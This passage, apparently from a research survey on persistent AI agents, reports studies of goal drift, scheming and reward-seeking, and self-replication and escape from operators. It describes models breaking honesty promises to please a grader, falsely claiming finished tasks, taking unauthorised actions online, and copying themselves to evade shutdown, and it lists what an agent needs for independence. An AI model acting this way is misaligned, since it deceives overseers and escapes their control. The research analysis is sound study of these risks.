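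In a harder version, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it didn't sell quite all of the shares it should have.

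Across the models, failing to sell the wrong shares was a bigger problem than buying more of them. A persistent agent could easily make a similar mistake by starting a new task correctly but failing to cancel a subscription or standing order from the old one.

### Taking over a weaker agent's work

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the original test, with clearer instructions, to newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models showed no drift over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o-mini still drifted.

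Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had managed for 30 quarters, during which it had drifted from its profit goal. Each new model could see that history and had the same instructions. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and GPT-5-mini did so only with the clearer instructions.

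When the history also included a temporary goal that lasted 32 quarters, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others used new money to buy the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they already held.

The effect depends on the job. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent only had to rank patients, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The agent was instructed to put insured patients first and pressured to put the sickest first, so many people would prefer an agent that drifted. A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its instructions, not how much harm it does.

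Agents can also fail to change course when their operators want them to. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its standing instructions to favour low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version that reasons at length usually switched. An operator who looked only for changes in behaviour would have missed this failure.

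All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may recover more easily. The result still matters when an operator upgrades a running agent to a better model, because the new model may not correct the old one's errors. It would be safer to give the new model the original instructions and a checked list of facts than the old model's entire history.

### Why agents drift

**Imitation** is probably the main cause in these experiments. A history with thirty examples of one kind of decision makes another more likely, regardless of the instructions at the top. Arike and colleagues tested this against the idea that instructions lose influence as they get further away. When they replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, drift mostly fell sharply. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with a meaningless sentence, and the agents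 did worse the more of these replies there were. Most of the correlations in this second test were not statistically significant, so its evidence is only suggestive. The later finding that better models pick up drift from GPT-4o-mini's history also supports imitation as the explanation.

Starting fresh each session should therefore help, because it removes most of the past behaviour an agent could copy. The agent with the chair frames, for example, started fresh each morning.

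**A subgoal can displace the goal it was meant to serve.** Suppose a charity tells an agent to save £20,000 so that the charity can hire a nurse. If the agent keeps saving past that amount and advises against the hire, saving has become its goal in practice. Arike and colleagues designed the temporary profit goal to look for early signs of this. But an agent that keeps buying profitable shares may only be repeating what it did before. It would be better evidence of a new goal if the agent found new ways to make money in situations its history didn't cover.

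**Instructions can disappear from summaries.** Suppose an agent summarises its history at the end of each working day, working from the previous summary, and each summary has a 98% chance of keeping a particular rule. The probability that the rule survives 50 summaries, or ten working weeks, is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

An agent that began with ten such rules would have between three and four left on average. The chance that a given rule remains falls below half after 35 summaries. If the scaffold instead reloads the rule from a fixed file every morning, it will still be in the context window on day 50.

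The calculation treats every rule and every summary alike. In practice, a rule that the agent uses daily will probably stay in the summary, while one that hasn't come up for a month looks unnecessary. But some of the most important rules rarely come up, such as never paying a supplier who has just changed bank details by email. If such a rule is dropped, the agent's behavior won't show it until a case arises where the rule applies.

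Reloading the rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the standing instructions, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed its old pattern, even though it had the new goal in its context at every step. Keeping instructions in a fixed file prevents the agent from losing them, but doesn't stop it from imitating the old pattern.

### When drift makes agents safer

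Although drift is a danger when an agent has a good goal, it offers some protection when the goal is harmful. An agent secretly pursuing a harmful goal for several months has to remember what it is doing, avoid contradicting itself and resist ordinary messages that pull it back to routine work. Menon and colleagues argue that the risk from deception is currently limited because agents can't hold to a goal over long contexts. They add that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

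If that is right, the protection is getting weaker, because developers have strong commercial reasons to make agents steadier. It may also be weakest when a person intends the harm. A fraudster can put a harmful goal in a fixed file as easily as an honest operator can put in a good one, and the agent will pursue it just as steadily.

A harmful goal that no person wrote down would have less to sustain it. If it arose by chance during one session, it would last beyond that session only if the agent recorded it in its notes, where someone could read it. A goal that came from training wouldn't depend on notes. Arike and colleagues tested only goals that they gave the agents in writing, as did Menon and colleagues, so their results don't show how long an agent would pursue a goal of its own.

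### Is sustained autonomous operation feasible yet?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February 2026 that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Agents had given away a newspaper kiosk's stock and lost money selling office snacks, and the better results came from simulations.

Part of that judgement is now out of date. GPT-6 Astra can make thousands of decisions over a simulated year without getting worse, and companies sell agents that keep working for a user between conversations. There is no longer much reason to expect an agent to become incoherent after a few weeks on a narrow job with clear records and somebody to ask, such as tracking deliveries from one supplier.

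The judgement is better supported for open-ended work without human help. All 15 of the businesses in Andon Labs' latest test lost money, most of the agents in *AutoVend* did worse than fixed rules, and the shop in San Francisco had no customers. A stronger test would leave one agent in charge of a real business for a full year, with a public record of every time a person stepped in. Existing trials with real customers either were much shorter or involved so much human help that the agent's own contribution is unclear.

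However, an agent that does its job badly can keep running for as long as somebody pays its bills. The San Francisco shop was still open while it lost money.

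## Would long tasks give an AI long-range goals of its own?

In the experiments on goal drift, researchers gave an agent a written goal and observed whether it kept to it. An agent could also have a goal that nobody wrote down, if training left it with a tendency to bring about some outcome regardless of its instructions. Such a goal matters more the further ahead it reaches. An agent that aims at an outcome three years away has much more reason to stay in operation and keep its permissions over that time than one that aims only to clear today's invoices.

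Some theorists expect training on long tasks to give an AI long-range goals, while others think an AI could do months of useful work without aiming at anything beyond the next step. Experiments from 2026 show that training can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader rewards, but they provide very little evidence about how far into the future its goals extend.

### Does finishing a long task require wanting the result?

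Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2023 that the ability to finish long tasks and the tendency to behave as if one wants things are more or less the same. Suppose an agent has six months to open a clinic. The builder goes bankrupt, the council refuses a permit and the new manager takes another job. An agent that opens the clinic anyway must have returned to the same goal after each setback. Soares calls this wanting in the behaviourist sense, because the term describes what the system does and implies nothing about feelings.

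The agent can't avoid this by writing a complete plan on the first day. If the project involves 20 decisions in a row and each can turn out in three ways, the plan has to cover 3^20 sequences of outcomes, or about 3.5 billion. Choosing each move after seeing what has happened so far is far easier, but whatever makes that choice has to keep aiming at the clinic.

Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting good food, warmth and friends, and later invented contraception. Training might similarly leave an AI with a mix of aims that happened to produce good scores. Soares expects an AI that is very good at getting round obstacles to treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

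In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an online discussion of this argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that the argument uses "want" in two senses. A system that is good at working out how to open the clinic may be just as good at working out how to close it if asked, in which case whoever writes the prompt controls what the system "wants". Arguments about AI risk need a stronger kind of wanting, which people can't control or test for. Christiano calls the move from one meaning to the other a sleight of hand.

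A participant who defends Soares replies that wanting comes in degrees, and that whether people can see and control an AI's aims is a separate question. On this view, today's agents already want things to some extent, but operators can choose what the agents want and read much of their reasoning. The danger comes later, if models can reason about their aims in ways people can't follow.

The evidence since 2023 partly supports both sides. Agents can now finish tasks that take people a working week, and they have become better at getting around obstacles, as Soares would expect. Many have remained easy to redirect, as Menon and colleagues found when they rewrote an agent's standing instructions. However, one participant on Christiano's side warned that this reassurance would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people and from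 software that engineers understand. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which weakens the reassurance.

### Survival and resources as means to an end

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with other goals. An agent opening a clinic and an agent mapping a coral reef both need money and computing time, and neither can finish if somebody deletes it.

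Bostrom claims only that survival is useful for a wide range of goals and situations. It is useful to an agent only if the agent's own continued work makes its goal more likely to be achieved. If an equally capable replacement would finish the clinic, the original agent can stop without setting back its goal. AI systems can arrange such a replacement much more easily than people can, because they can be copied. In Hao and Ho's study, models that identified with their goal nearly always accepted an identical replacement. An AI system's instrumental goal may therefore be to keep the project going, whichever instance does the work.

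Pursuing instrumental goals also has drawbacks. Gathering resources takes time that the agent could spend on the task itself, and people may notice and intervene. If the task takes only an hour, extra computing power will rarely help enough to justify a long effort to get it. Whether an agent pursues instrumental goals therefore depends heavily on how far ahead it looks.

### The effect of patience

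Researchers represent an agent's patience with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its full value. Suppose an agent can take 1 unit of reward now, or spend 10 steps securing its own continued operation and then receive 0.1 unit per step for ever. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), securing its continuation is worth

γ^10 × 0.1 ÷ (1 − γ).

| γ | Steps until a reward counts for half | Value of securing continuation | What the agent prefers |
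|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.35 | 1 unit now |
| 0.944 | 12 | 1.0 | Almost no preference |
| 0.99 | 69 | 9.0 | To secure its continuation |
| 0.999 | 693 | 99 | To secure its continuation |

These four agents seek the same reward, know the same facts, and differ only in patience, yet the patient ones put their own continuation first. None of them needs to value survival for its own sake.

The length of a step matters too. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward loses half its value after about an hour if each step takes a minute, but after about ten weeks if each step takes a day. Developers set a discount factor in some training algorithms, but it controls how much credit the algorithm gives earlier actions for later rewards. The trained model doesn't necessarily weigh the future in the same way.

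A deadline can have the same effect as impatience. Suppose an agent doesn't discount but counts only the first five payments of 0.1, because its job ends then. Securing its continuation is now worth only 0.5, so it takes the 1 unit. An agent can therefore be patient throughout a long task and still have no reason to continue after the task ends.

### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the claim about instrumental goals. For example, suppose an agent can accept shutdown or carry on to one of three other end states, and it stays permanently in whichever one it reaches. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn at random from the same distribution. A fully patient agent heads for the state with the highest reward. Because shutdown is only one of the four, there is a 75% chance that the agent avoids it. With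 99 alternatives to shutdown, the chance is 99%.

The theorems don't depend on one particular distribution. Turner and colleagues considered every way of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states, and proved that for most shuffles the best policy keeps more options open. They made several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
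- The agent follows an optimal policy, so it always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, in the sense that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger.
- For the results about end states, including shutdown, γ is close to 1.

An agent's patience, measured by γ, strongly affects whether it avoids shutdown. Suppose shutdown takes effect at once, but the agent needs ten steps without reward to reach any of the three alternatives. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that an optimal agent avoids shutdown is 0.75 × γ^10. That is 68% when γ is 0.99 but only 26% when γ is 0.9, so most of the less patient agents would choose shutdown.

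Critics point out that developers don't choose rewards at random. A company that rewards an agent for finishing its work and then stopping has deliberately chosen a goal for which stopping is best. A trained network is also not an optimal policy. Turner himself argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever processing led to reward, which need not include any aim of getting reward.

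Researchers later tried to close this gap. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many non-optimal decision procedures, as long as changing the procedure's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards and then meets a new situation. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent would still probably avoid shutdown.

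That proof assumes the agent already has a goal that covers outcomes it never encountered in training. Whether training on long tasks produces such a goal is disputed, and a theorem can't settle it. The theorems are most useful as a warning that a patient agent will usually have a reason to keep going if its goal was chosen without much attention to stopping.

### How could training produce a goal that outlasts it?

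In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task, such as a day of programming that ends with a score. In a 2023 report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an episode more strictly, as the period over which training actively pushes the model to get better results. If the score depends only on what happens that day, training does not directly reward the model for anything it achieves next month. Carlsmith describes two ways the model might come to aim at next month's results anyway.

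The long-range goal might arise by itself. Suppose training favours models that try to make software reliable. A model that tries to keep the software reliable until six o'clock this evening would earn the same score as one that tries to keep it reliable with no end time. The end time is an extra condition that doesn't affect the score, so training may never add it.

Training could also favour a long-range goal because having one can lead a model to score well. Suppose a model has a goal that lies years ahead and understands that developers will change its weights if it scores badly. It then has a reason to score well, so that its goal survives training. Training would reinforce whatever produced the high scores, including the long-range goal. Carlsmith calls a model that behaves well in training for this kind of reason a schemer.

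Training should weaken the habit behind the first route, because an agent that spends the last hour of an eight-hour day on improvements that won't help until next month has only seven hours for the work it is scored on. Developers can also test for long-range goals by offering a model a large gain after the episode ends in return for a small loss now. But this test works only if the model acts openly on its goals. A model that understood the test could hide its goals by turning down the later gain and waiting. Screening for long-range goals is therefore likely to be most effective early in training, before the model knows much about its situation.

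Longer tasks make the screening harder. A model trained on one-hour tasks doesn't need to plan for next week, so such planning would stand out. But a model trained on month-long projects has to plan weeks ahead to do well, and developers would have to find out whether it would keep planning past the end of the project.

Researchers also disagree about which aims training is likely to produce. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A schemer, by contrast, has to work out why a high score would help with something else. Carlsmith discusses the opposing argument that a great many long-range aims would each give a model a reason to score well, so training has more chances to produce one of them. In 2023 Carlsmith gave a personal estimate, not based on measurements, of about 25%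 for the probability of scheming if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that were capable of it.

### Can people get long work out of short tasks?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed in 2019 that advanced AI could take the form of comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, then delivers a result. For the clinic, one service might draft several plans, another might check their costs, and a third might find builders who are free in May. People choose the plan and decide when each service runs, so the clinic can open without any single service having the goal of opening it.

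The agent that tracked the chair frames worked rather like this, because a task file carried its aim from one short session to the next.

Developers can divide up the training as well. A participant in the discussion of Soares's argument describes an agent with a six-month objective whose work a person reviews one hour at a time, rating each hour by how much it seems likely to help. Training then rewards work that looks promising to the reviewer, so the model is more likely to end up aiming at the reviewer's approval than at the outcome six months away. Hourly ratings also avoid a six-month wait for each score. The same participant compares such systems to companies, which can reach long-run goals even though many of the people in them don't care about those goals.

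Hourly reviews could make the agent less effective, though. A reviewer may undervalue an hour of groundwork that only becomes useful in the fourth month, and a competitor that trains on final results may end up with a better agent. Some work is also hard to divide, such as METR's example of debugging a complex system.

Soares's defenders could also point out that bounded services can add up to a long-range agent. If a scheduler keeps restarting them until the clinic opens, the whole system returns to its target after every setback, which is what Soares means by wanting. Drexler's supporters could answer that the target is then stored in a file that people can change. This answer is strong if developers train the services separately, but weaker if they train the whole system on long-run results, because the weights may then encode part of the target.

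Even an undivided agent could work on a long task without caring what happens afterwards. A translator may spend a year on a novel and stop thinking about it once it is sent to the publisher. Similarly, the undiscounted agent that counted five payments placed no value on a sixth. But it is hard to know whether a particular model has such a limit. If every training task ended when the score arrived, the model's behaviour in training is weak evidence of what it would do with more time.

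Chai and Railton accept that current AI systems mostly get their aims from their operators, but they argue that being an agent doesn't require this. Humans and other natural agents change their ultimate goals as well as their plans. Fixed responses take less thought and work well in familiar conditions, but they make an agent less able to adapt. Companies that want adaptable agents may therefore have a commercial reason to let them revise more of their own goals.

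An AI whose aims come only from its operator can still form dangerous sub-goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases from security testing in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for the tests, and in three of the cases a mistake in a test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic blames its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with those faults could do serious damage in an afternoon, even if it had no long-range goals.

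### Do models learn to please their grader?

Different aims can lead to the same behaviour in training, which makes it hard to tell what a model has learned. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar mix-up involving the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that aims at the grader's approval looks the same as one that does what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed.

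Researchers trained two copies of a model on about 9,200 invented documents each, including memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of Python code and the users another, while the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party rewarded but never how AI models responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each chose the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of its users'.

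The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preferences, models often assumed that everyone else shared them. A switch in style could then have been an attempt to help the users. Højmark and colleagues also tested the full method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

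The next test compared saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

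| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version often wrote in its reasoning that it was making this choice. Training a model to cheat on tests also had a large effect. Versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points without such training and 86 points with it.

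This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks will score well. It isn't evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, because the tested versions had no safety training. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others, and it may not generalize to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. One failed replication on a different model can't show which differences between the training runs matter.

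The study provides much less evidence about goal horizon. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek the grader's approval as an end in itself from models that seek it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their measure gives the same result for both kinds, so the 87% result fits either. A model that cares only about its score may have a horizon that ends with the task, perhaps within a few minutes, while a model protecting another aim could be one of Carlsmith's schemers, with a horizon of years.

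A variation on the method might tell them apart. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that developers leave high-scoring models unchanged, and another copy that developers heavily retrain them. A model that seeks only a high score should behave the same way in both cases, while one protecting a long-range aim would have a reason to do worse on purpose if it believed a high score would lead to retraining.

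Even a short-sighted reward-seeker could cause trouble if it runs as an agent for months. Højmark and colleagues point out that its good behaviour depends on a grader, which by their definition can include a monitor that watches the model in use. If people stop checking the agent's work, it has no approval to seek, and its behaviour becomes hard to predict. A model that sought approval only to protect another aim would have no reason to behave well once nobody could affect that aim.

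### Which habits does varied training favour?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues on 3 December 2026, introduces a mathematical framework for working out why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to quantify arguments that researchers have mostly made in words. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

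An invented example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model starts with ten narrow tricks, each of which works in a different environment, and one general strategy that works in all ten but is 1,000 times rarer than any trick. Each practice round takes place in one environment and multiplies the weight of every strategy that works there by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, the trick for that environment and the general strategy have both grown by a factor of about 21,000, so the trick is still 1,000 times more common. If the 1,000 rounds are instead spread evenly over the ten environments, each trick grows by a factor of only 2.7 in its 100 rounds. The general strategy still grows by a factor of about 21,000 and ends up nearly eight times as common as any trick.

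An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold fall in its starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor.

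This matters for persistent agents because companies want them to handle all kinds of work and have good reason to train them on it. But a strategy can be general without being long-range. A model could search every workspace for the script that will grade it and finish each search in minutes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" for any pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result, including short-range ones such as closing an open bracket in code.

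Varied training might also favour long-range goals, because a schemer's strategy of working out what earns a high score and doing it would succeed in many environments too. The prediction about variety doesn't show whether training is more likely to produce a short-sighted reward-seeker or a far-sighted schemer. Researchers would need to measure how common each is at the start and how much the schemer's extra reasoning hurts its performance to find out.

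### Can a system keep itself going without looking ahead?

In an experiment from September 2026, a simulated system behaved in ways that kept it going, although no part of it planned ahead. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) simulated a body moving around a virtual Petri dish under the control of a very small program. In the versions with sensors, the program was 20 numbers that converted the current readings into a push. It had no instructions to find food, received no reward and could not detect how long it had left to run.

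Each program ran until its internal clock expired, and the clock counted down twenty times more slowly near food. A slightly altered copy of one of the surviving programs then took over the body. Programs that stayed near food lasted longer, so they had more chances to leave copies. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 of these lines in parallel for 100 lifetimes and repeated each condition three times.

In one version, a built-in guidance signal brought the body close to the food but was out of date. The programs went from spending 3.4% of their time near food at the start to between 68% and 86% by the end, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push that ignored the sensors. Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the food sensor. Programs that could no longer change steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it, while populations that could still change recovered in all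 three runs.

The programs also developed a shortcut that Shkolnikov had not planned. When the guidance signal was accurate, a nearly constant backward push kept the body just inside the feeding area without using the sensors. Shkolnikov's hand-built controller, which did use the sensors, performed better, but selection converged on the simpler shortcut.

Each program reacted only to the present moment, so its goal horizon was close to zero. Selection still produced behaviour that kept programs running, because programs that behaved otherwise disappeared. Shkolnikov says the results don't establish planning, long-horizon operation or self-preservation by an individual program. The experiment used three runs per condition and a single simulated body, so it shows only that the mechanism can work.

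Shkolnikov would like to build something similar into AI agents deliberately. An "artificial id" would determine what an agent should keep doing, drop or take up next, while a language model worked out how to do it. The id would replace some of the rules that engineers write into the scaffold, and its priorities would carry over from one task to the next. Shkolnikov has not yet tested this combination. If it worked, it would be a more direct route to an agent with lasting goals of its own than training on long tasks, because it is designed to give the agent such goals.

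Selection could also affect ordinary commercial agents whose weights never change. Suppose operators renew agents that report steady success, cancel those that report problems, and copy the notes and settings of the renewed agents into new ones. Over time, the agents still running would tend to be those whose notes led them to report success, whether or not their work had gone well.

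## Could an AI keep itself running without its operators?

An agent can pursue a goal only while a computer runs it, and so far an operator has nearly always paid for that computer. If the operator stopped paying or tried to shut the agent down, the agent would need its own income and accounts, and somewhere else to run, to keep going. In tests, models can now complete many of the steps this would take. They are less reliable at completing all of them in a row, and the tests leave out some of the hardest parts, such as earning enough to pay for a computer every month for a year.

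### What independence would take

An agent without an operator would need:

- a model, either as a copy of the weights or through an account with a company that sells access to one
- computing power, which means accelerators if the agent runs the weights itself, or an ordinary small server if it buys access
- enough income to pay for both
- accounts with banks, cloud companies and marketplaces, many of which ask customers to prove who they are
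- maintenance, since passwords expire, prices change and software needs updating
- a way to survive attempts to remove it, including by its former operator.

None of this takes exceptional ability. Many people with no special training rent a server, pay the bill and install the updates. But losing any one of the six can stop the agent. If it had a 70% chance of keeping each of them for a year, and the risks were independent, it would have only a 12% chance of keeping all six.

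### Self-sovereign agents

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that meets all these needs. A self-sovereign agent can get and spend the resources it needs to keep running, and can plan and act online without ongoing human participation. It works without real-time oversight, funds itself without a fixed human sponsor, adapts when conditions change, and can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down. The paper calls this last property persistence, but it is a much stronger condition than continuing beyond one session. For example, the agent with the chair frames lasted six weeks, but the manager could have stopped it at any time.

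They describe four levels on the way there.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Works on long tasks, using accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | End the program or withdraw its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Earns at least as much as it spends | Shut down the one host or account it depends on |
| 3. Replicating | Starts new instances elsewhere and passes on its memory and funds | Remove instances faster than new ones start |
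| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and adopts changes to its own methods and code | As at level 3, but the agent adjusts to what people try |

Products such as dots and Muse are at level 1. An agent at level 2 could have a million dollars and still stop running as soon as its host switched it off.

To reach level 2, an agent needs an expected income that covers its model use, other tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent paid for only half the jobs it attempts spends twice as much on its model per payment as one paid for every job.

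An agent can meet the definition without rebelling. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the agent's main goal, such as making money, and that the agent never rewrites it. The developer may then lose interest or disappear while the agent keeps running. Qu and colleagues argue that the necessary parts already exist, including digital wallets that software can control and companies that accept cryptocurrency for computing, and conclude that such agents are possible in the near term.

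They also identify four technical gaps. First, there is a lack of evidence about whether agents can earn enough to support themselves. On some benchmarks, agents produce work worth more than it costs to run them, but they do one isolated task at a time and don't have to find customers. When Andon Labs had agents run 15 real online businesses, all 15 lost money. Second, online platforms check identities and ban automated accounts. Third, people will try to trick the agent into handing over its money. The newspaper kiosk's owners could absorb such a loss, but an agent that depends on its own savings might not recover. Fourth, the agent has to adapt as prices and rules change, and an adjustment that raises this week's income may damage a method that had worked for months.

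Existing experiments show how fragile an AI agent's income can be. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete. Most systems of this kind rely on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, so one change in a platform's policy could end them. The case that each necessary part exists is convincing, but it isn't evidence that the parts would work together for a year.

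### Which steps do models fail?

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, the best-known set of self-replication tests. It covers four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. Models attempted its 20 groups of tasks in a sealed-off environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

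AISI tested seven models. The best one scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. A task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. That is a lenient standard for an agent that may get only one chance, because a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

Models did well at renting computers, where a provider's website sets out each step. They failed the identity check completely, and AISI concluded that they would have great difficulty using ordinary financial services without "human enablers". They also struggled to get past realistic protections on weights and to set up copies that would keep running. Some of these failures may not reflect the limits of the models' abilities, because a few models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue,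 while others claimed to have finished when they had done nothing.

Scores have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. Models still did worst at the later stages, setting up copies and maintaining access to the machines. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI also said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

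In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the *International AI Safety Report*. Models could not reliably complete key steps such as identity checks, and they had persisted despite shutdown attempts only in certain laboratory settings. In one such study, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. SOCK, a later benchmark than RepliBench, ranks models by how well they can replicate and persist. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), models pass SOCK's lower levels, which include copying weights out of places with simple security.

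A test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), shows a different weakness. The researchers made each agent part of an online service and told it to keep that service available. An automated process then kept shrinking the service to free up resources. Adding copies helped only briefly, so the agent had to notice this and move to a separate service.

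Of the 21 model versions tested, 18 launched at least one new copy in some of their runs, but only seven completed the move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, completing the move in 70% of runs, while the version that reasons at length did so in only 40%. Mistral Small 3.1 launched copies in every run but never completed the move. Some agents kept repeating an action that had already stopped working. Others failed to detect that they had succeeded and went on making unnecessary copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash launched copies in every run and made the most unnecessary ones, but it completed the move in only 20% of runs.

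Liu and colleagues read too much into the move when they call it an escape and describe the agents' behaviour as self-preservation. A human engineer with the same instructions would also have tried to keep the service up. The agents already had permission to start services, and they didn't have to earn money or prove an identity. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so newer ones would probably do better. In an earlier version of the experiment, where agents had to keep up with demand from users, larger models in the same family tended to replicate more, but some highly capable models stayed within their limits.

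In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that in its tests, language-model agents could spread between computers without human help.

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) then used cheap internet-connected devices to test whether an AI could spread without a data centre (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. In October, Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would be able to complete the whole sequence in these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The copies would spread slowly, doubling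 in number over days, but there would be no central place to switch them off.

"Simplified" here means that the researchers had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics also object that the experiments don't show self-replication, because the model in control was running elsewhere. This is a serious objection to treating the result as independence, because if copies depend on a controller somewhere else, people can stop them all by shutting it down. It is a weaker objection to the forecast, which concerns what small models will be able to do once they improve.

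### What would it cost to keep running?

The cost depends mostly on whether the agent runs the model itself. Suppose it rents eight accelerators at $3 an hour each. There are about 730 hours in a month, so the bill is

8 × $3 × 730 = $17,520,

and every copy that hosts its own model this way has to earn that much. Eight accelerators would be enough to run the trillion-parameter model described earlier.

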